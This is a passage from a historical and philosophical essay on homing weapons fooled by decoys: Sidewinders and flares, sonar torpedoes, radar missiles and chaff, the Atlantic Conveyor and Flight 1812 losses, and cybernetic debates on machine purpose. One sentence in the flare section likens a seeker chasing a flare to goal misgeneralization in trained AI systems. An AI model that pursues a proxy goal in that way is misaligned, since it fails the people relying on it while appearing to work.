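The clearest case of a Sidewinder hitting the wrong aircraft happened in training on 7 April 1961, when two F-100 fighters of the New Mexico Air National Guard practised attacks on a B-52 bomber, the *Ciudad Juarez*. According to the Super Sabre Society, an association of F-100 pilots, the fighters carried live Sidewinders wired so that only the seekers would work. One of the pilots, First Lieutenant James van Scyoc, was the squadron's safety officer and had written its procedures for the missile. With one switch set not to fire and a circuit breaker off, a launch should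 have been impossible.

The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records that the exercise had included five simulated missile attacks and some simulated gun attacks. Van Scyoc was closing in for a final practice Sidewinder attack when one of the missiles launched. He called a warning over the radio, but the missile homed on the engines nearest the fuselage on the bomber's left side. Three of the eight people on board died.

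A board of inquiry found van Scyoc blameless. *Missile Mishap with Bomber* (1961), a wire report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reports that a short circuit had sent the firing signal while all the missile switches were off. Firing normally took four steps in sequence, and the board thought vibration might have set off the missile. The article relied on Air Force sources because the board had not yet published its findings.

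The fault was in the wiring, and the seeker worked as designed. The exercise had also given it an almost perfect shot, because it reproduced every condition of a real attack except the launch. To practise properly, a pilot had to come up behind the bomber, at the right distance, with the seeker switched on and giving the growling tone that meant it had detected the heat of the bomber's engines.

All the safeguards in these accounts were meant to prevent a launch. After launch, the Sidewinder had no equivalent of FIDO's depth ceiling to protect friendly aircraft. An American bomber and a Soviet one could fly at the same height and speed, and their engines gave off similar heat.

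### Flares

A decoy flare is a small piece of hot-burning material that an aircraft drops when its crew thinks a missile is coming. The reticle in a seeker like the AIM-9B's selects small, bright sources, which include flares.

When the engine and the flare are both in view, the seeker combines their signals. Close to the centre of the disc, each source pulls the mirror roughly in proportion to its brightness and its distance from the centre, and the mirror settles where the pulls balance. If the flare is four times as bright as the engine, the balance point is four-fifths of the way from the engine to the flare. As the flare slows and drops behind, the balance point moves with it, until the aircraft passes out of the seeker's narrow view and only the flare is left.

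A flare works on the same principle as the towed noisemaker, but it soon burns out, so the crew has to release it at about the right moment. They may not know when that is, because a heat-seeking missile sends out no signal of its own, and a pilot may have no warning until it comes into sight.

The Soviet Union soon had a Sidewinder seeker to study. In September 1958 a Sidewinder hit a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot landed with the missile still in the aircraft. Soviet factories were producing a copy by early 1960, according to Hpasp. Smithsonian magazine reports that the Soviets worked from stolen plans instead, though they may have had both. Anyone designing a Soviet flare could therefore have tested it against a close copy of the American seeker.

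### Telling a flare from an aircraft

Brightness can't separate a flare from an engine, so designers looked for other differences.

One is colour, in the sense of how a source divides its radiation between wavelengths. Hotter objects give off a larger share of their radiation at shorter wavelengths. For an ideal radiating body, doubling the temperature halves the wavelength at which it is brightest. A seeker can measure the radiation in two bands of wavelength and divide one measurement by the other:

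colour ratio = strength in the shorter band / strength in the longer band

A small source nearby can look as bright as a large one far away, but their colour ratios still differ if they are at different temperatures, because distance weakens both bands by about the same factor. The ratio changes a little with distance because air absorbs some wavelengths more than others. A typical flare burns hotter than the metal of an engine, so its ratio is higher.

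A flare also reaches full brightness very quickly, and a circuit can detect the sudden increase. It loses speed as soon as it leaves the aircraft, while the aircraft flies on. A seeker with a narrow view can detect this from how fast the source moves across that view.

Each of these checks depends on an assumption about flares or aircraft. An aircraft's heat also rises when the pilot opens the throttle, so a seeker that reacts to every jump would sometimes reject its real target. If it reacts only to very large jumps, it will accept some flares. Hpasp describes later decoys whose radiation is close to that of an aircraft, which makes comparing two bands much less useful.

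The reticle picked out sources that resembled a distant engine. A check for colour or sudden brightening instead rejects sources that resemble a flare, and the missile follows whatever is left. The check's success depends on how well the designers know the flares the missile will meet.

### American flares and Soviet flares

A story about the AIM-9P, a later Sidewinder that the Air Force developed mainly for export, shows how a missile designed to reject its own side's flares can still be fooled by the enemy's. Palmer (2012), in *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron*, reposted it from an article by the aviation journalist Bill Sweetman. A former member of a secret American unit that flew Soviet fighters in Nevada recalled that in 1987 the AIM-9P ignored American flares and went straight for its target. When the unit tried Soviet flares, the missile went for the flares. "We had designed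 it to reject American flares," the speaker explained. The Soviet flares were "dirty, and none of them looked the same", and they differed from American ones in burn time, intensity and separation.

Palmer does not name the speaker, but it was very probably John Manclark. arcivanov (2012) quoted the remark about flares in *statja pro opfor usaf*, a flight-simulator forum thread. A reply there quotes a remark that the MiG-23 would "accelerate until it blew up". The National Interest's *Yes, U.S. Air Force Pilots Flew Russian MiG-23 Fighters (They Hated Them)* attributes that remark to Manclark, who commanded the unit, the 4477th Test and Evaluation Squadron, from 1985 to 1987.

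If so, the speaker was in a good position to know. The official U.S. Air Force biography, *John T. Manclark*, confirms the command and adds that Manclark later directed test and evaluation for the whole Air Force, including work on captured and purchased foreign equipment. The flares in the story could plausibly have come from a dispenser that the CIA had supplied from a Soviet Su-25 shot down in Afghanistan. The squadron's mechanics had it working on a MiG-21 within four hours.

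The quotation is still one person's memory of a test 25 years earlier. It does not give the number of trials or make clear whether pilots fired missiles or only carried them and watched where the seekers pointed. It also does not identify which of the several AIM-9P versions they used, and the missile directory mentions improved resistance to decoys only for the AIM-9P-5.

If the story is accurate, American tests before the Soviet flares arrived could not distinguish a missile that recognised aircraft from one that recognised American flares, because both would ignore an American flare and hit the target. More tests of the same kind would not have helped. If a missile ignores the flare in 100 out of 100 trials, its true failure rate is below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for flares like those in the trials.

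When a heat-seeking missile chases the sun or a flare, the failure is close to what AI researchers call goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system in new conditions pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The difference is that engineers fitted the missile's seeker to its targets by hand.

The Soviet flares may instead have been better decoys, perhaps because they were brighter or more like an engine, and would have drawn away any seeker of the time. In that case, the fault was that the American tests were too easy, rather than that the missile was designed around American flares. The speaker's description of dirty, irregular flares fits the design explanation better. A rule based on American flares would have assumed that flares burn consistently, and poor quality control would have been enough to make it fail. To tell the two explanations apart, testers would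 have needed to try the AIM-9P against a wide range of flares, including bad American ones.

Under either explanation, the testers needed the enemy's equipment. The speaker had also seen this with ground-based missile systems. Whenever the Americans built a simulator of a Soviet system and later obtained the original, the two did not match. The Allies had learned the same lesson from the T5, discovering its wide weave only when they ran captured torpedoes. According to the speaker, flares had also exposed problems in other American weapons that were still in service in 2012, but the speaker would not discuss them.

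### Seekers that form an image

A reticle seeker reduces everything in view to one changing signal. An imaging seeker has a grid of detectors, like the sensor in a digital camera, and records where the heat is within the view. A flare appears as a spot, and an aircraft as a shape if it is close enough to fill several detectors.

The Navy began work on an imaging Sidewinder, the AIM-9R, in 1986. It flew in 1990, but the Navy ran out of money for it and cancelled production in 1992. The AIM-9X, which has an imaging seeker, entered service in 2003. Smithsonian magazine describes it as far better than earlier Sidewinders at distinguishing targets from flares, but gives no figures.

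An image helps more at close range. A hypothetical seeker might have 100 detectors across a view 4 degrees wide. At 10 kilometres, each detector would cover about 7 metres, so a fighter 14 metres long would fill two of them and have no recognisable shape. At 1 kilometre, it would fill 20. For the first part of a long flight, such a missile would still be following a hot spot and would need the older checks to tell whether that spot was the right target.

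At closer range, designers have to decide which shapes, and which changes in shape, count as an aircraft. Hpasp explains that an imaging seeker can detect a decoy even if it has the same colour as an aircraft, because the heat from a burning cloud of material spreads and changes in a way that an aircraft's does not. This describes the target in more detail than "small and bright", but designers still have to base that description on examples, and a seeker tested only against its own side's decoys could fail as the AIM-9P reportedly did.

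Some aircraft now carry a laser that dazzles the seeker instead of offering it something else to follow. Hpasp describes newer seekers that can withstand the laser and home on it, as Hammond's torpedo was meant to home on an enemy's searchlight. Hpasp expects aircraft to respond by towing the laser behind them, as the Allies towed their noisemakers in 1943.

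## Sonar and radar homing on the wrong echo

Heat-seeking missiles and passive torpedoes follow energy that a source gives off, so their decoys must produce heat, as flares do, or sound, as noisemakers do. A decoy for a weapon that steers by echoes only has to reflect a pulse from the weapon or from a radar elsewhere, as rocks, waves, wakes, docks, bubbles and strips of metal all do. Engineers call these unwanted echoes clutter, or also reverberation when they occur underwater. This section covers only weapons that follow reflections, not missiles that home on an enemy's radar transmitter.

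### The Mark 22 and the first 30 metres

Westinghouse and Bell Telephone Laboratories put active homing into a full-sized electric torpedo, the Mark 22. According to Milford's history for the Naval Submarine League, its transducer sent out a pulse at 28 kilohertz and picked up the echo on separate left and right halves. An echo from the left reached the left half a fraction of a cycle before the right half, and a circuit turned that difference into a change of course. A gyroscope held the new course until the next echo.

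The sea itself also returned echoes, and the strongest came from nearby. The designers therefore kept the receiver off for 40 milliseconds after each pulse. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater and has to go out and back, so the nearest reflector that the torpedo could detect was at a distance of:

1,500 × 0.04 / 2 = 30 metres

The torpedo also lost any target closer than 30 metres, but by then it was already pointing at the ship, and the gyroscope kept it on a straight course.

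Reverberation from beyond 30 metres was weaker but still a problem, so the designers made the amplifier's gain, the factor by which it multiplies a signal, start low after each pulse and rise with time. The invented figures below show why this helps, assuming the reflectors are spread evenly through the water. A ship's echo falls with the square of the distance because the sound weakens both on the way out and on the way back. Reverberation falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to distance, because a pulse that has spread out strikes more reflectors at once.

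| Distance | Reverberation | Ship's echo | Reverberation with rising gain | Ship's echo with rising gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 10 | 300 | 1 | 30 |
| 100 metres | 3 | 27 | 1 | 9 |
| 300 metres | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the torpedo turns toward any signal stronger than 2. With constant gain, it would detect the ship at 300 metres, but it would also turn toward empty water within 150 metres. With rising gain, the reverberation stays at 1 and the ship stands out at every distance.

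Rising gain can't reject a single object, such as a rock, that returns as strong an echo as a ship at the same distance. The Mark 22 never encountered that problem in battle. Its guidance worked, but it steered only left and right, and by 1944 the Navy preferred torpedoes that could also steer up and down.

### The Mark 32 and moving echoes

General Electric and Harvard built competing versions of the Mark 32 torpedo. Each had to steer by 30-millisecond echoes about 0.7 seconds apart, whereas FIDO had a continuous signal. In 0.7 seconds, sound can travel to a reflector 525 metres away and back. An echo from anything farther away would arrive after the next pulse and appear to come from something close.

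Like the Mark 22, General Electric's version briefly switched off its receiver and used rising gain. Its left-and-right steering was kept very simple to save weight. With no echo, the torpedo circled to the left. When an echo arrived, the rudder went hard right and stayed there until about a second after the last echo, then went left again. The torpedo therefore followed one end of the submarine, though the delay in its turns carried it in toward the middle.

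The Naval Submarine League's *U.S. Navy's First Active Acoustic Homing Torpedoes*, by Tom Pelick, describes a problem unrelated to clutter. A submarine returns one echo from far away, but at close range its bow, stern and conning tower each return their own. These separate echoes confused the horizontal steering even when the torpedo had found the right target.

Harvard's version also selected echoes by their Doppler shift, the change in frequency that a moving reflector causes. An echo from an approaching submarine is slightly higher in pitch than one from still water, and an echo from a departing submarine is slightly lower:

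change in frequency = 2 × speed along the line to the torpedo × frequency / speed of sound

The circuit accepted echoes only from objects moving faster than 1.2 knots, or 0.62 metres per second. A later torpedo with the same system operated at 60 kilohertz. At that frequency, an object moving at 1.2 knots shifts the echo by about 49 hertz, less than a tenth of one percent. The torpedo's own motion at 12 knots shifts every echo from ahead by ten times as much, so the useful measurement is the difference in frequency between an object's echo and the echoes from the water around it.

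A short pulse makes such a small difference hard to measure because it contains a wider spread of frequencies. The spread is roughly one divided by the pulse's length. A 30-millisecond pulse covers about 33 hertz, so a 49-hertz shift stays visible, but a 10-millisecond pulse covers about 100 hertz and would hide it. One of the designers told Pelick about starting the pulse more gradually, which also narrowed the spread.

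Doppler selection removed most reverberation and also wakes, which stay nearly still in the water after the ship has gone, but it removed some submarines too. The Doppler shift depends only on how fast the submarine is moving toward or away from the torpedo, so a submarine crossing the torpedo's line of sight at a right angle causes no shift. By simple geometry, a submarine making 3 knots would escape detection within about 24 degrees of broadside, and one making 1.2 knots or less would escape at any angle.

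General Electric's version could detect these slow targets but gave more false alarms. The Navy chose it for the few Mark 32s built during the war, then used Harvard's approach in the Mark 37, its main submarine-launched weapon against submarines from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s. The Mark 37 could also home passively, which partly made up for its weakness against slow submarines, but submarines make little noise at low speed.

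### Bold and the sonar operator

From 1942, U-boats could eject a decoy called Bold, a small canister that reacted with seawater to give off hydrogen bubbles. It hung at about 30 metres for 20 to 25 minutes, and its bubbles returned an echo like a submarine's to Asdic, the British name for sonar. The Royal Navy called it the Submarine Bubble Target.

Bold's known effect was on sonar operators, who could lead an escort to waste time and depth charges on the bubbles while the U-boat moved away. The homing torpedo a U-boat was likely to meet was FIDO, which followed propeller noise. Bold did not imitate that noise, though its bubbles might have muffled the propellers a little. None of the wartime Mark 32s saw action, so Bold was never used against an American active homing torpedo. Accounts of decoys still often group Bold with noisemakers as a defence against homing torpedoes.

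The bubble cloud might well have diverted General Electric's version. That torpedo could run for 24 minutes, about as long as the bubbles lasted, and could not distinguish a submarine from a stationary cloud that reflected sound as strongly. Harvard's version should have rejected the cloud, which drifted with the water and so lacked the Doppler shift of a moving submarine. A later German decoy, Sieglinde, moved under its own power and could have produced that shift.

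An escort's crew could also correct a mistake in a way the torpedo could not. They knew roughly where the submarine had been, and if an echo stayed in one place for too long, they could search somewhere else.

### The Bat and the docks

The American Navy's Bat was a glide bomb that sent out radar pulses and steered toward their echoes. A patrol bomber released it from more than 15,000 feet. Radio waves travel about 200,000 times as fast as sound in seawater, so an echo from 30 metres away returns in 0.2 microseconds, but clutter is much the same problem for radar as for sonar.

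A ship in open water is a good target for such a weapon. The sea's surface reflects much of a slanting pulse away from the radar, while a ship's upright sides and corners send a lot of it back. Docks and warehouses have upright sides and corners too. A hypothetical radar beam 5 degrees wide would cover nearly 440 metres at 5 kilometres, enough to include a moored ship and the dock beside it. Timing the echoes would not separate them, because both are about the same distance away. Doppler selection would not help either, since neither is moving.

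According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, tests of the Bat in late 1944 went fairly well and the Navy declared it ready in January 1945, but near land it tended to home on docks and other unwanted objects. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *23 Apr 1945* dates the Bat's first combat use to that day, when a Navy squadron launched two at ships in Balikpapan Harbor, Borneo, the kind of place where a radar seeker has most trouble.

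Opinions of the Bat differ. The directory calls its success rate "mediocre at best". NIST, the American standards agency, describes it as homing on ships, bridges and other targets with "deadly precision", but NIST's predecessor built the bomb, so the agency has a reason to be generous. Neither source gives a count of hits. A seeker's tendency to turn toward large upright structures helps when the target is a bridge, but it is a fault when the target is a ship next to a dock.

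### Chaff against the Styx

Chaff, the radar equivalent of Bold, is a cloud of thin metal strips that returns an echo. Its most famous success came in October 1973, when Israeli missile boats fought the Egyptian and Syrian navies. The Arab boats carried the Styx, a Soviet anti-ship missile with a radar seeker and a range of about 25 nautical miles. Israel's missile, the Gabriel, had a range of only 12, so the Israeli boats had to cross about 13 miles under fire before they could fire back.

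Herut Tzemah, the Israeli navy's chief electronics officer, had designed jammers to mislead the Styx missile's radar. According to Mosaic's *How Israel Spirited Five Boats Out of France and Transformed Naval Warfare* (2020), chaff rockets were only a backup, and the Israelis could not find out whether either worked until someone fired a real missile at them.

Both seem to have worked, since nobody reports a hit on an Israeli boat. Schulte (1994), in *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*, counts 47 Styx launches in the war and no hits on Israeli vessels, and mentions reports of as many as 55 launches. Heller, in *The Impact of Insignificance*, gives 52. The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) puts the number at about 50 and the damage at a few shrapnel marks on one boat.

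The Styx had done far better earlier. Schulte's cases add up to 13 missiles, fired by Egyptian crews at the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967 and by Indian crews at ships and oil tanks around Karachi in 1971, and 11 of them hit something. None of these targets used countermeasures. The fall from 11 hits out of 13 to 0 out of 47 is much too large to be luck.

Chaff's share of the fall is harder to determine. The Israeli boats were small, and in 1970 Egypt had tested the Styx on an even smaller vessel, the fishing boat *Orit*. All four missiles missed, although one came close enough to sink it. Heller lists several other Israeli measures, including jammers, sharp manoeuvres and a radar-absorbing coating on the bows. The boats also charged straight at the enemy to offer a smaller target. Gunners shot down three incoming missiles, though many of the officers involved thought that the electronic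 measures had already diverted them or were about to.

Some of the missiles may never have been aimed at a boat. The Israelis fired chaff early, partly to get the other side to launch from as far away as possible. We Are The Mighty's *The Israeli Navy fought the first surface battle between missile boats*, a popular account that gives little detail on its evidence, reports that Syrian crews mistook chaff clouds for boats and launched at them. If so, the chaff deceived crews before launch as well as seekers after it, and the total of 47 does not distinguish between these two effects.

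A real ship can also stop returning a usable echo. Schulte suggests that one of the four missiles fired at *Eilat* missed because too little of the hull was still above water. The same thing seems to have happened in 1988, when an American Harpoon missed the Iranian patrol boat *Joshan* after five other missiles had hit it.

### Where the missile goes next

A towed noisemaker protected a ship by attracting a torpedo until the torpedo's battery ran down. Chaff can't attract a missile for that long, because the missile crosses the cloud in a second or two and comes out with its engine running and its seeker still on. What happens next depends on what lies beyond the cloud. On 12 October 1973, two Egyptian boats fired four Styx missiles at three Israeli landing ships. The missiles missed and exploded inland.

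In battles off Latakia on 10 October and Tartus on 11 October, Syrian boats sheltered behind merchant ships and darted out to fire. Schulte records that Israeli Gabriel missiles then hit two merchant ships at Latakia and sank a Russian one at Tartus. A merchant ship is much larger than a patrol boat and normally returns a stronger radar echo, so the merchant ships in effect acted as decoys.

Wikipedia's *Battle of Latakia* gives a different account, attributing hits on a Greek and a Japanese merchant ship in the harbour to Syrian missiles that it describes as malfunctioning or losing guidance. It places these hits in the first battle off Latakia, while Schulte's two merchant ships belong to the second, four nights later. Both may have happened, or these may be conflicting accounts of one event. Schulte's version is somewhat better supported because it is part of a systematic list of launches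 and hits. But CIMSEC's *Orit*, an article from a naval affairs centre, says that none of the Styx missiles hit their "intended targets", which does not rule out Wikipedia's version.

### The loss of *Atlantic Conveyor*

The best-documented case of a missile passing one ship and hitting another is from the Falklands War. On 25 May 1982, two Argentine aircraft launched two Exocet missiles at the British carrier group. Warships fired chaff, and both missiles hit *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship carrying helicopters and stores, starting fires that the crew could not control. Twelve men died. The losses included three Chinook and six Wessex helicopters, according to a government statement in Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*HC Deb 06 July 1982 vol 27 c87W*).

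The government gave its account of the attack the following April, in Hansard's *HC Deb 25 April 1983 vol 41 cc264-5W* (1983). The missiles did not lock on to any warship and instead picked up *Atlantic Conveyor* at the edge of their search area. The member of Parliament who asked about the attack had assumed that the target was the carrier HMS *Hermes*, but the minister replied only that the missiles had been fired at the carrier group.

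Later writers disagree about which ship was the missiles' original target. Schulte says it was the frigate HMS *Ambuscade*, whose chaff drew the missiles away until they homed on *Atlantic Conveyor* beyond it. *Modelling the Argentine Exocet Attack of 25th May 1982*, which presents research by Gordon Brooks, argues that it was the carrier *Hermes*. Brooks plotted the ships' positions and found that *Ambuscade* and *Hermes* lay along the same line from the aircraft, so each captain could reasonably think that his own ship was the target. The pilots had seen one small radar echo with two large ones behind it and chosen the largest, which was probably *Hermes*.

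If the pilots aimed at *Ambuscade*, chaff saved the frigate, but if they aimed at *Hermes*, the missiles might have passed *Ambuscade* anyway. In Brooks's reconstruction, the missiles turned on their seekers about five miles short of the carrier's original position, with roughly half a minute of flight left. Chaff may have distracted them at first. They then searched again with *Hermes* and *Atlantic Conveyor* ahead. Witnesses on the carrier's bridge saw the missiles come straight at the bow and turn aside at the last moment.

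*Hermes* had turned to face the missiles, which made its echo smaller. *Atlantic Conveyor* should have turned its stern to them, as it carried cluster bombs near the bow. The missiles were coming from a bearing of 310 degrees, so the right course was 130. *Atlantic Conveyor* was on 170 and needed to turn 40 degrees to port. Instead *Hermes* ordered it to turn to port *onto* 040, which would have put it exactly side-on to the missiles. Brooks thinks someone in a hurry changed "port 40 degrees" to "port, course 040".

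A finding of the official Board of Inquiry, quoted by Think Defence, a British defence blog, complicates this slightly. It has the ship still turning, and passing through about 90 degrees, when the missiles struck the port quarter. If they were still coming from 310, the ship was then 40 degrees away from stern-on. It was 40 degrees away on the other side when the turn began. Treating the ship as a rectangle 212 metres long and 28 wide gives the width it would have shown to the missiles:

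| Course | Width facing the missiles |
|---|---|
| 170° (before the turn) | 158 metres |
| 130° (stern-on, the correct course) | 28 metres |
| 90° (when hit, according to the Board) | 158 metres |
| 040° (the course ordered) | 212 metres |

The ship was therefore probably not "almost side-on", as Brooks describes it, and may have been no wider a target than if it had never turned. The order still mattered, because a ship that stopped at 130 would have shown less than a fifth of that width. (Width is only a rough guide to the strength of an echo, which also depends on the shape of the hull.)

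The mistaken course has led to suspicion that the Navy sacrificed *Atlantic Conveyor* to save the carrier. Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the group, had written that he was prepared to lose a big merchant ship rather than a carrier, and had stationed two merchant ships elsewhere as dummy carriers. But Woodward told Brooks that he would never have authorised turning a ship without chaff into danger, and would have countermanded the order had he known of it. The captain of *Hermes* could not explain the order either. An error is more likely, since a deliberate plan would hardly have depended on a turn that the ship had no time to finish. The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falkland Conflict* lists a file of the inquiry's witness statements that is still closed, so more evidence may yet appear.

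The attack also shows how much a success rate depends on what one counts. Schulte counts the same two missiles twice, as two misses against *Ambuscade* and two hits on *Atlantic Conveyor*. He concludes that chaff and similar measures defeated every missile wherever an alert defender used them. That is true of individual ships in his list, but both missiles the Argentines fired at the group hit a ship in it.

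### Siberia Airlines Flight 1812

On 4 October 2001, Ukrainian forces in Crimea fired an S-200 anti-aircraft missile at a target drone during an exercise. A Russian Tupolev Tu-154 airliner flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk was crossing the Black Sea at 11,100 metres. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001* records that the missile missed the drone, homed on the airliner and exploded about 15 metres above it. All 78 people on board died.

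Ukraine at first denied responsibility. Officials, including President Leonid Kuchma, argued that the airliner had been too far away; reports put the distance at 250 to 270 kilometres. Felstead replied in *Ukrainian missile was culprit in Black Sea shoot-down*, a report for the defence publisher Jane's that October, that the latest version of the missile system, the S-200D, could reach 300 kilometres. The investigators' final report names an earlier version, the S-200V, so Felstead's figure does not quite answer the objection, but the physical evidence does. Searchers found fragments like those of an S-200, and small metal balls like the ones in its warhead, in the wreckage and in the bodies of victims. The final report states that the warhead of an S-200 missile launched from near Feodosia, in Crimea, struck the aircraft.

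How the missile came to follow the airliner is less certain. Flight International reported the investigators' initial conclusion that it had missed the drone and homed on the Tupolev. Felstead suggests it flew on and found a new target with its own "active seeker". But the S-200 uses semi-active homing, in which a ground radar sends out the signal and the missile steers by the reflection. The missile could have homed on the airliner only if the ground radar's beam was also hitting the plane.

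A radar beam continues past the drone and widens, so at 250 kilometres a beam one degree across would be more than 4 kilometres wide. An airliner far behind the drone, but in nearly the same direction, could have been inside the beam and would have returned a much stronger echo than a small drone at the same distance. The crew's radar may instead have moved onto the airliner by mistake. In that case the error began on the ground, and the missile followed the echo its operators had unknowingly selected. The final report's closing statement identifies the missile and its launch site, but not which of these explanations is correct.

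## What the torpedo was seeking, according to philosophers

When a homing torpedo spends its battery circling a noisemaker, the crew has missed its target, but whether the torpedo has also missed depends on what its goal was and whether a machine can have one. Philosophers have argued about both questions since January 1943, when a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a short paper that used a homing torpedo as its example of a machine with a purpose.

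In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to make purpose respectable in science again. Teleology, which explains things by the ends they serve, had a bad reputation because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. Their alternative came partly from war work, in which Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device that would predict where an aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between the present state and an intended one.

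### Torpedoes, guns and clocks

Rosenblueth and colleagues studied objects by their inputs and outputs and set aside what the objects are made of. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object has a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. For a torpedo, contact with a hull would be such a condition.

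By this definition, many useful machines have no purpose of their own. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but it does not work toward any final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but someone can just as well fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how it works. By contrast, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

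Unlike the gun, the torpedo has negative feedback, meaning that the results of a device's action return to it as a signal and oppose any departure from some condition. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, gives the example of a toilet tank. When the water falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes. In FIDO, the signals from the hydrophones moved the rudder, and the turn then changed the signals.

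"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) is not quite consistent about whether purpose always needs feedback. In one passage it does, but the paper's classification also includes purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as that of a machine aimed at a light it can't detect. An ordinary torpedo on a preset course likewise can't detect the ship it is aimed at, though its gyroscope uses feedback to hold the course. The T5 therefore changed class about 400 metres after firing, when its hydrophones took over from its gyroscope.

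The classification also separates pursuers that head for where a target is, as an amoeba does, from those that head for where it will be, as a cat does when chasing a mouse. The T5 was the first kind and the Sidewinder the second, but a decoy could divert either.

### Signals from the goal

Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that an object needs "signals from the goal" at some time to reach that goal. When a T5 chases a ship that has no noisemaker, the signals come from the ship's propellers and the U-boat crew wants to hit the ship, so nobody has to choose whether the goal is the source of the signals or the crew's intended target. When the ship tows a noisemaker 200 yards astern, the torpedo can follow the noisemaker's signals instead, and the source and the intended target are then different objects.

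If a torpedo's goal is whatever sends the signals that guide it, then a torpedo circling a noisemaker has found its goal. If the goal is the ship, the guiding signals do not come from the goal, so the torpedo shows no feedback behaviour toward the ship. Something outside the loop, such as the crew's intention, must then make the ship the goal. But a gun also has a purpose of that kind, and the example was meant to show that a homing torpedo differs from a gun.

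Near its end, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes purposeful behaviour as controlled by its error, the difference between the object's present state and the final state that an observer interprets as its purpose. FIDO's left-and-right steering circuit measured only the difference between two hydrophone signals. On a narrower reading, then, the torpedo was seeking equal signals, and it reached its goal as soon as it pointed at the noise, perhaps hundreds of yards from anything it could hit.

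How well the captured T5s did in the American trials depends on what their goal is taken to be. A T5 weaving behind a loud noisemaker spent much of its time turning away from equal signals, so it did badly if equal signals were its goal. It did well if its goal was the source of the noise, since it stayed with the noisemaker. If its goal was the ship, it nearly always failed.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) describes one way a purposeful machine can fail. A machine chasing a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly and overshoot further the other way, until it misses the light. The paper compares this to what happens when a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, lifts a glass of water. The patient's hand swings more and more widely, and the water spills. In both cases the feedback is faulty. When a torpedo circles a noisemaker,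 its feedback works but it has reached the wrong target, and the paper has no category for that kind of failure.

The paper describes its own definition as vague. Because the definition uses the word "interpret", a U-boat captain could interpret the torpedo's behaviour as directed to the ship, while the ship's crew could interpret it as directed to the noisemaker. But if both interpretations are equally good, the torpedo's purpose is no longer intrinsic to it.

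### Taylor's objections and the car

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) criticised the basic terms of *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. That paper defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Taylor noted that a still object would then show behaviour whenever other things moved around it, so a moored buoy would be behaving as a convoy sailed past. The paper also did not define "correlation", its word for the relation between an object and its goal. Taylor took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship.

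If a goal is only a final condition in a definite relation to another object, almost any ending could be a goal. A torpedo with a dead battery comes to rest on the seabed, and by this definition resting there could be its goal. Requiring feedback excludes this example, because the torpedo does not correct its course toward the seabed, but it does not exclude a noisemaker, which the torpedo does steer toward.

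He also doubted that anyone could identify a lifeless thing's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He analyzed purpose in terms of belief and desire, using both broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses can be said to have believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. On this analysis, a helmsman who steers for a noisemaker is fooled because he wants to reach a ship and falsely believes the noisemaker is one. A torpedo has no beliefs, so the noisemaker defeats only the purposes of the people who built and fired the torpedo.

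Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he objected to almost everything in the paper. One of their examples, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, is a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver.

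Suppose two cars are chasing a man along a road, one driven by a person and the other a mechanical car that steers by the colour of the man's coat. While he stays on the road, there may be no difference in how the cars behave. If he throws his coat over a hedge, the human driver would probably keep after him, while the mechanical car would turn toward the hedge. Anyone who had watched only the first part of the chase would have said that both cars were trying to run the man down, and would have been wrong about the mechanical one.

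Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept this, because the thrown coat produces a difference in behaviour, and they were classifying behaviour. But they would have to give up their description of the mechanical car, since its goal would have been the coat all along.

They seem to have been willing to accept that kind of result. According to Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, they pointed out in the same reply that a weapon's organisation might direct it to kill innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. So the designer's intentions do not settle what the weapon's goal is. Applied to the T5, this means that the torpedo really was seeking the noisemaker, or its own U-boat when it circled back, and that its designers had meant one goal and built another. (Wiener returned to this gap in a warning of 1960.)

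Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on purpose in living things, sides with the critics. In a tradition going back to Aristotle and Kant, an organism has intrinsic purpose because its own activity serves its growth, survival and reproduction. A knife has extrinsic purpose, which comes from its maker or user. Nahas argues that extrinsic purpose cannot be the only kind, because it depends on someone who already has purposes, and that the cybernetic account leaves that person out.

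The torpedo is a good example for this argument because it gains nothing from sinking a ship and destroys itself in the process. But knowing whose purpose a torpedo serves is little help in predicting its course, as the T5's weave showed.

### The cat at the mousehole

Later philosophers tried to define goals by patterns of success instead of signals. They looked for plasticity, which means reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence, which means making up for disturbances along the way. FIDO showed both in homing on a source of noise. An aircraft could drop it on any side of a submarine, and it corrected its course if the submarine turned.

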